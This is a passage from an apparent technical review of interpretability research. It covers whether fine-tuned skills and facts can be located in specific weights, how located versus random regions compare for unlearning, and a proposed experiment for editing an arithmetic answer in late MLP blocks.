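where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With invented weights $(1, 2, 3)$ before fine-tuning and $(1.1, 2.5, 3.2)$ after it, the region $\gamma = (0, 1, 0)$ gives $(1, 2.5, 3)$. The skill counts as localised if the region is tiny and the grafted model performs almost as well as the fine-tuned one.

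Grafting tests an intervention directly, because the weights it locates are the ones it changes. But it locates only what fine-tuning added. The pretrained weights may account for most of the model's performance on the task, and a small change may only direct an existing ability to a new task. Changing another region might also work equally well, and Chang and colleagues object that such methods rely on task performance without checking the location itself.

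Unlearning, which means making a trained model lose certain information while keeping the rest, is a harder test than adding a skill. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the choice of site affects how robust the result is. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the method first uses probes or path patching to find the components that look up a fact, then fine-tunes only those.

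There is a plausible reason why that should help. Fine-tuning a late block might lower the score of "Seattle" on the training prompts while earlier blocks still retrieve "Seattle" and pass it on. A different phrasing could then bring the answer back. If training instead disrupts the lookup, later blocks never receive the fact. On this account, we need to distinguish blocks that retrieve information from those that adjust the output, and an ablation score alone isn't enough to do so.

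### Localised unlearning since 2025

More recent work is divided. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions of a model removed knowledge as well as changing the regions thought to hold it. *LACUNA* (2026) reports that Lee and colleagues (2025) also concluded that targeting the located weights does not cause unlearning to succeed. These findings extend Hase and colleagues' result from editing single facts to unlearning.

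However, *LACUNA* also cites work that reversed unlearning, which is evidence that the usual measures don't detect whether information is gone. Two methods that only suppress an answer will look equally good on those measures wherever they act. So the tie between random and chosen regions is stronger evidence about suppressing an answer than about erasing it. It doesn't refute the claim in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, which concerns robustness.

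A fair test would require knowing where the information is. *LACUNA* explains that researchers can't use an attribution method to find out, because the test would then measure only whether two methods agree, and both could be wrong. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the information into known weights, but they didn't use those models to compare unlearning methods.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) offers a different explanation for the conflicting results. Applications such as unlearning often report that training located weights works far better than training random ones, which contradicts the paper's own comparison in other kinds of further training. The researchers suggest that components can move during training, making earlier locations out of date, but that circuits made of MLP blocks resist moving. To test this, they chose to unlearn facts about biology, which depends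 mainly on MLP blocks, and the ability to continue a repeated pattern, which depends mainly on attention. If they're right, localisation should be a better guide for MLP blocks than for attention heads, although this would not show that the block was correctly identified in the first place.

Evidence for MLP targets also comes from models that take both images and text. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) treats a component's causal involvement and its suitability for editing as separate questions. To make models forget particular identities, the researchers chose certain MLP layers using causal tracing, weight transplantation and interference analysis. Those layers proved important for forgetting the identities selectively without any training examples of what to keep. Because the choice drew on all three methods, the result doesn't show that tracing alone would have been enough.

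*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) separates the two questions further. It holds the unlearning objective fixed and examines which weights that objective should update, and whether the choice should change later. Evidence about location is one input to this decision, but an intervention can also work without it. RMU, a method for removing hazardous knowledge, trains a lower layer to turn the model's representation of dangerous text into fixed noise, so the layers above can't use it, wherever the knowledge is stored.

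### Editing a single sum

None of these experiments edits the weights of late MLP blocks to change a sum. The transfers between formats in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* corrected sums through late neurons, but only temporarily and with activations from runs that already had the right answer.

A permanent edit would be harder to confine. Suppose a researcher wants to change a model's answer to "17 + 25 =" to "43" and leave everything else the same. If late neurons respond to ranges and remainders, as Nikankin and colleagues found, the value vector of a neuron that responds to results between 40 and 50 affects every sum in that range. Changing it might produce "43" here but also make the model get "20 + 24 =" wrong. ROME could instead use the whole pattern of coefficients at the last token as its key, but sums with similar numbers probably produce similar patterns.

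To test whether late blocks are a special place to intervene, one would make the same edit in a late block, an earlier block and a randomly chosen block, with the same limit on its size. The test prompts would include "25 + 17 =", the same sum in words, other sums with the answer 42, and sums with nearby answers. If the late block encodes the finished answer regardless of which numbers were added, an edit there that changes the answer to "25 + 17 =" should tend to change the answer to "20 + 22 =" as well. If the block receives the two numbers separately and combines them, the edit might affect "17 + 25 =" but not "20 + 22 =".
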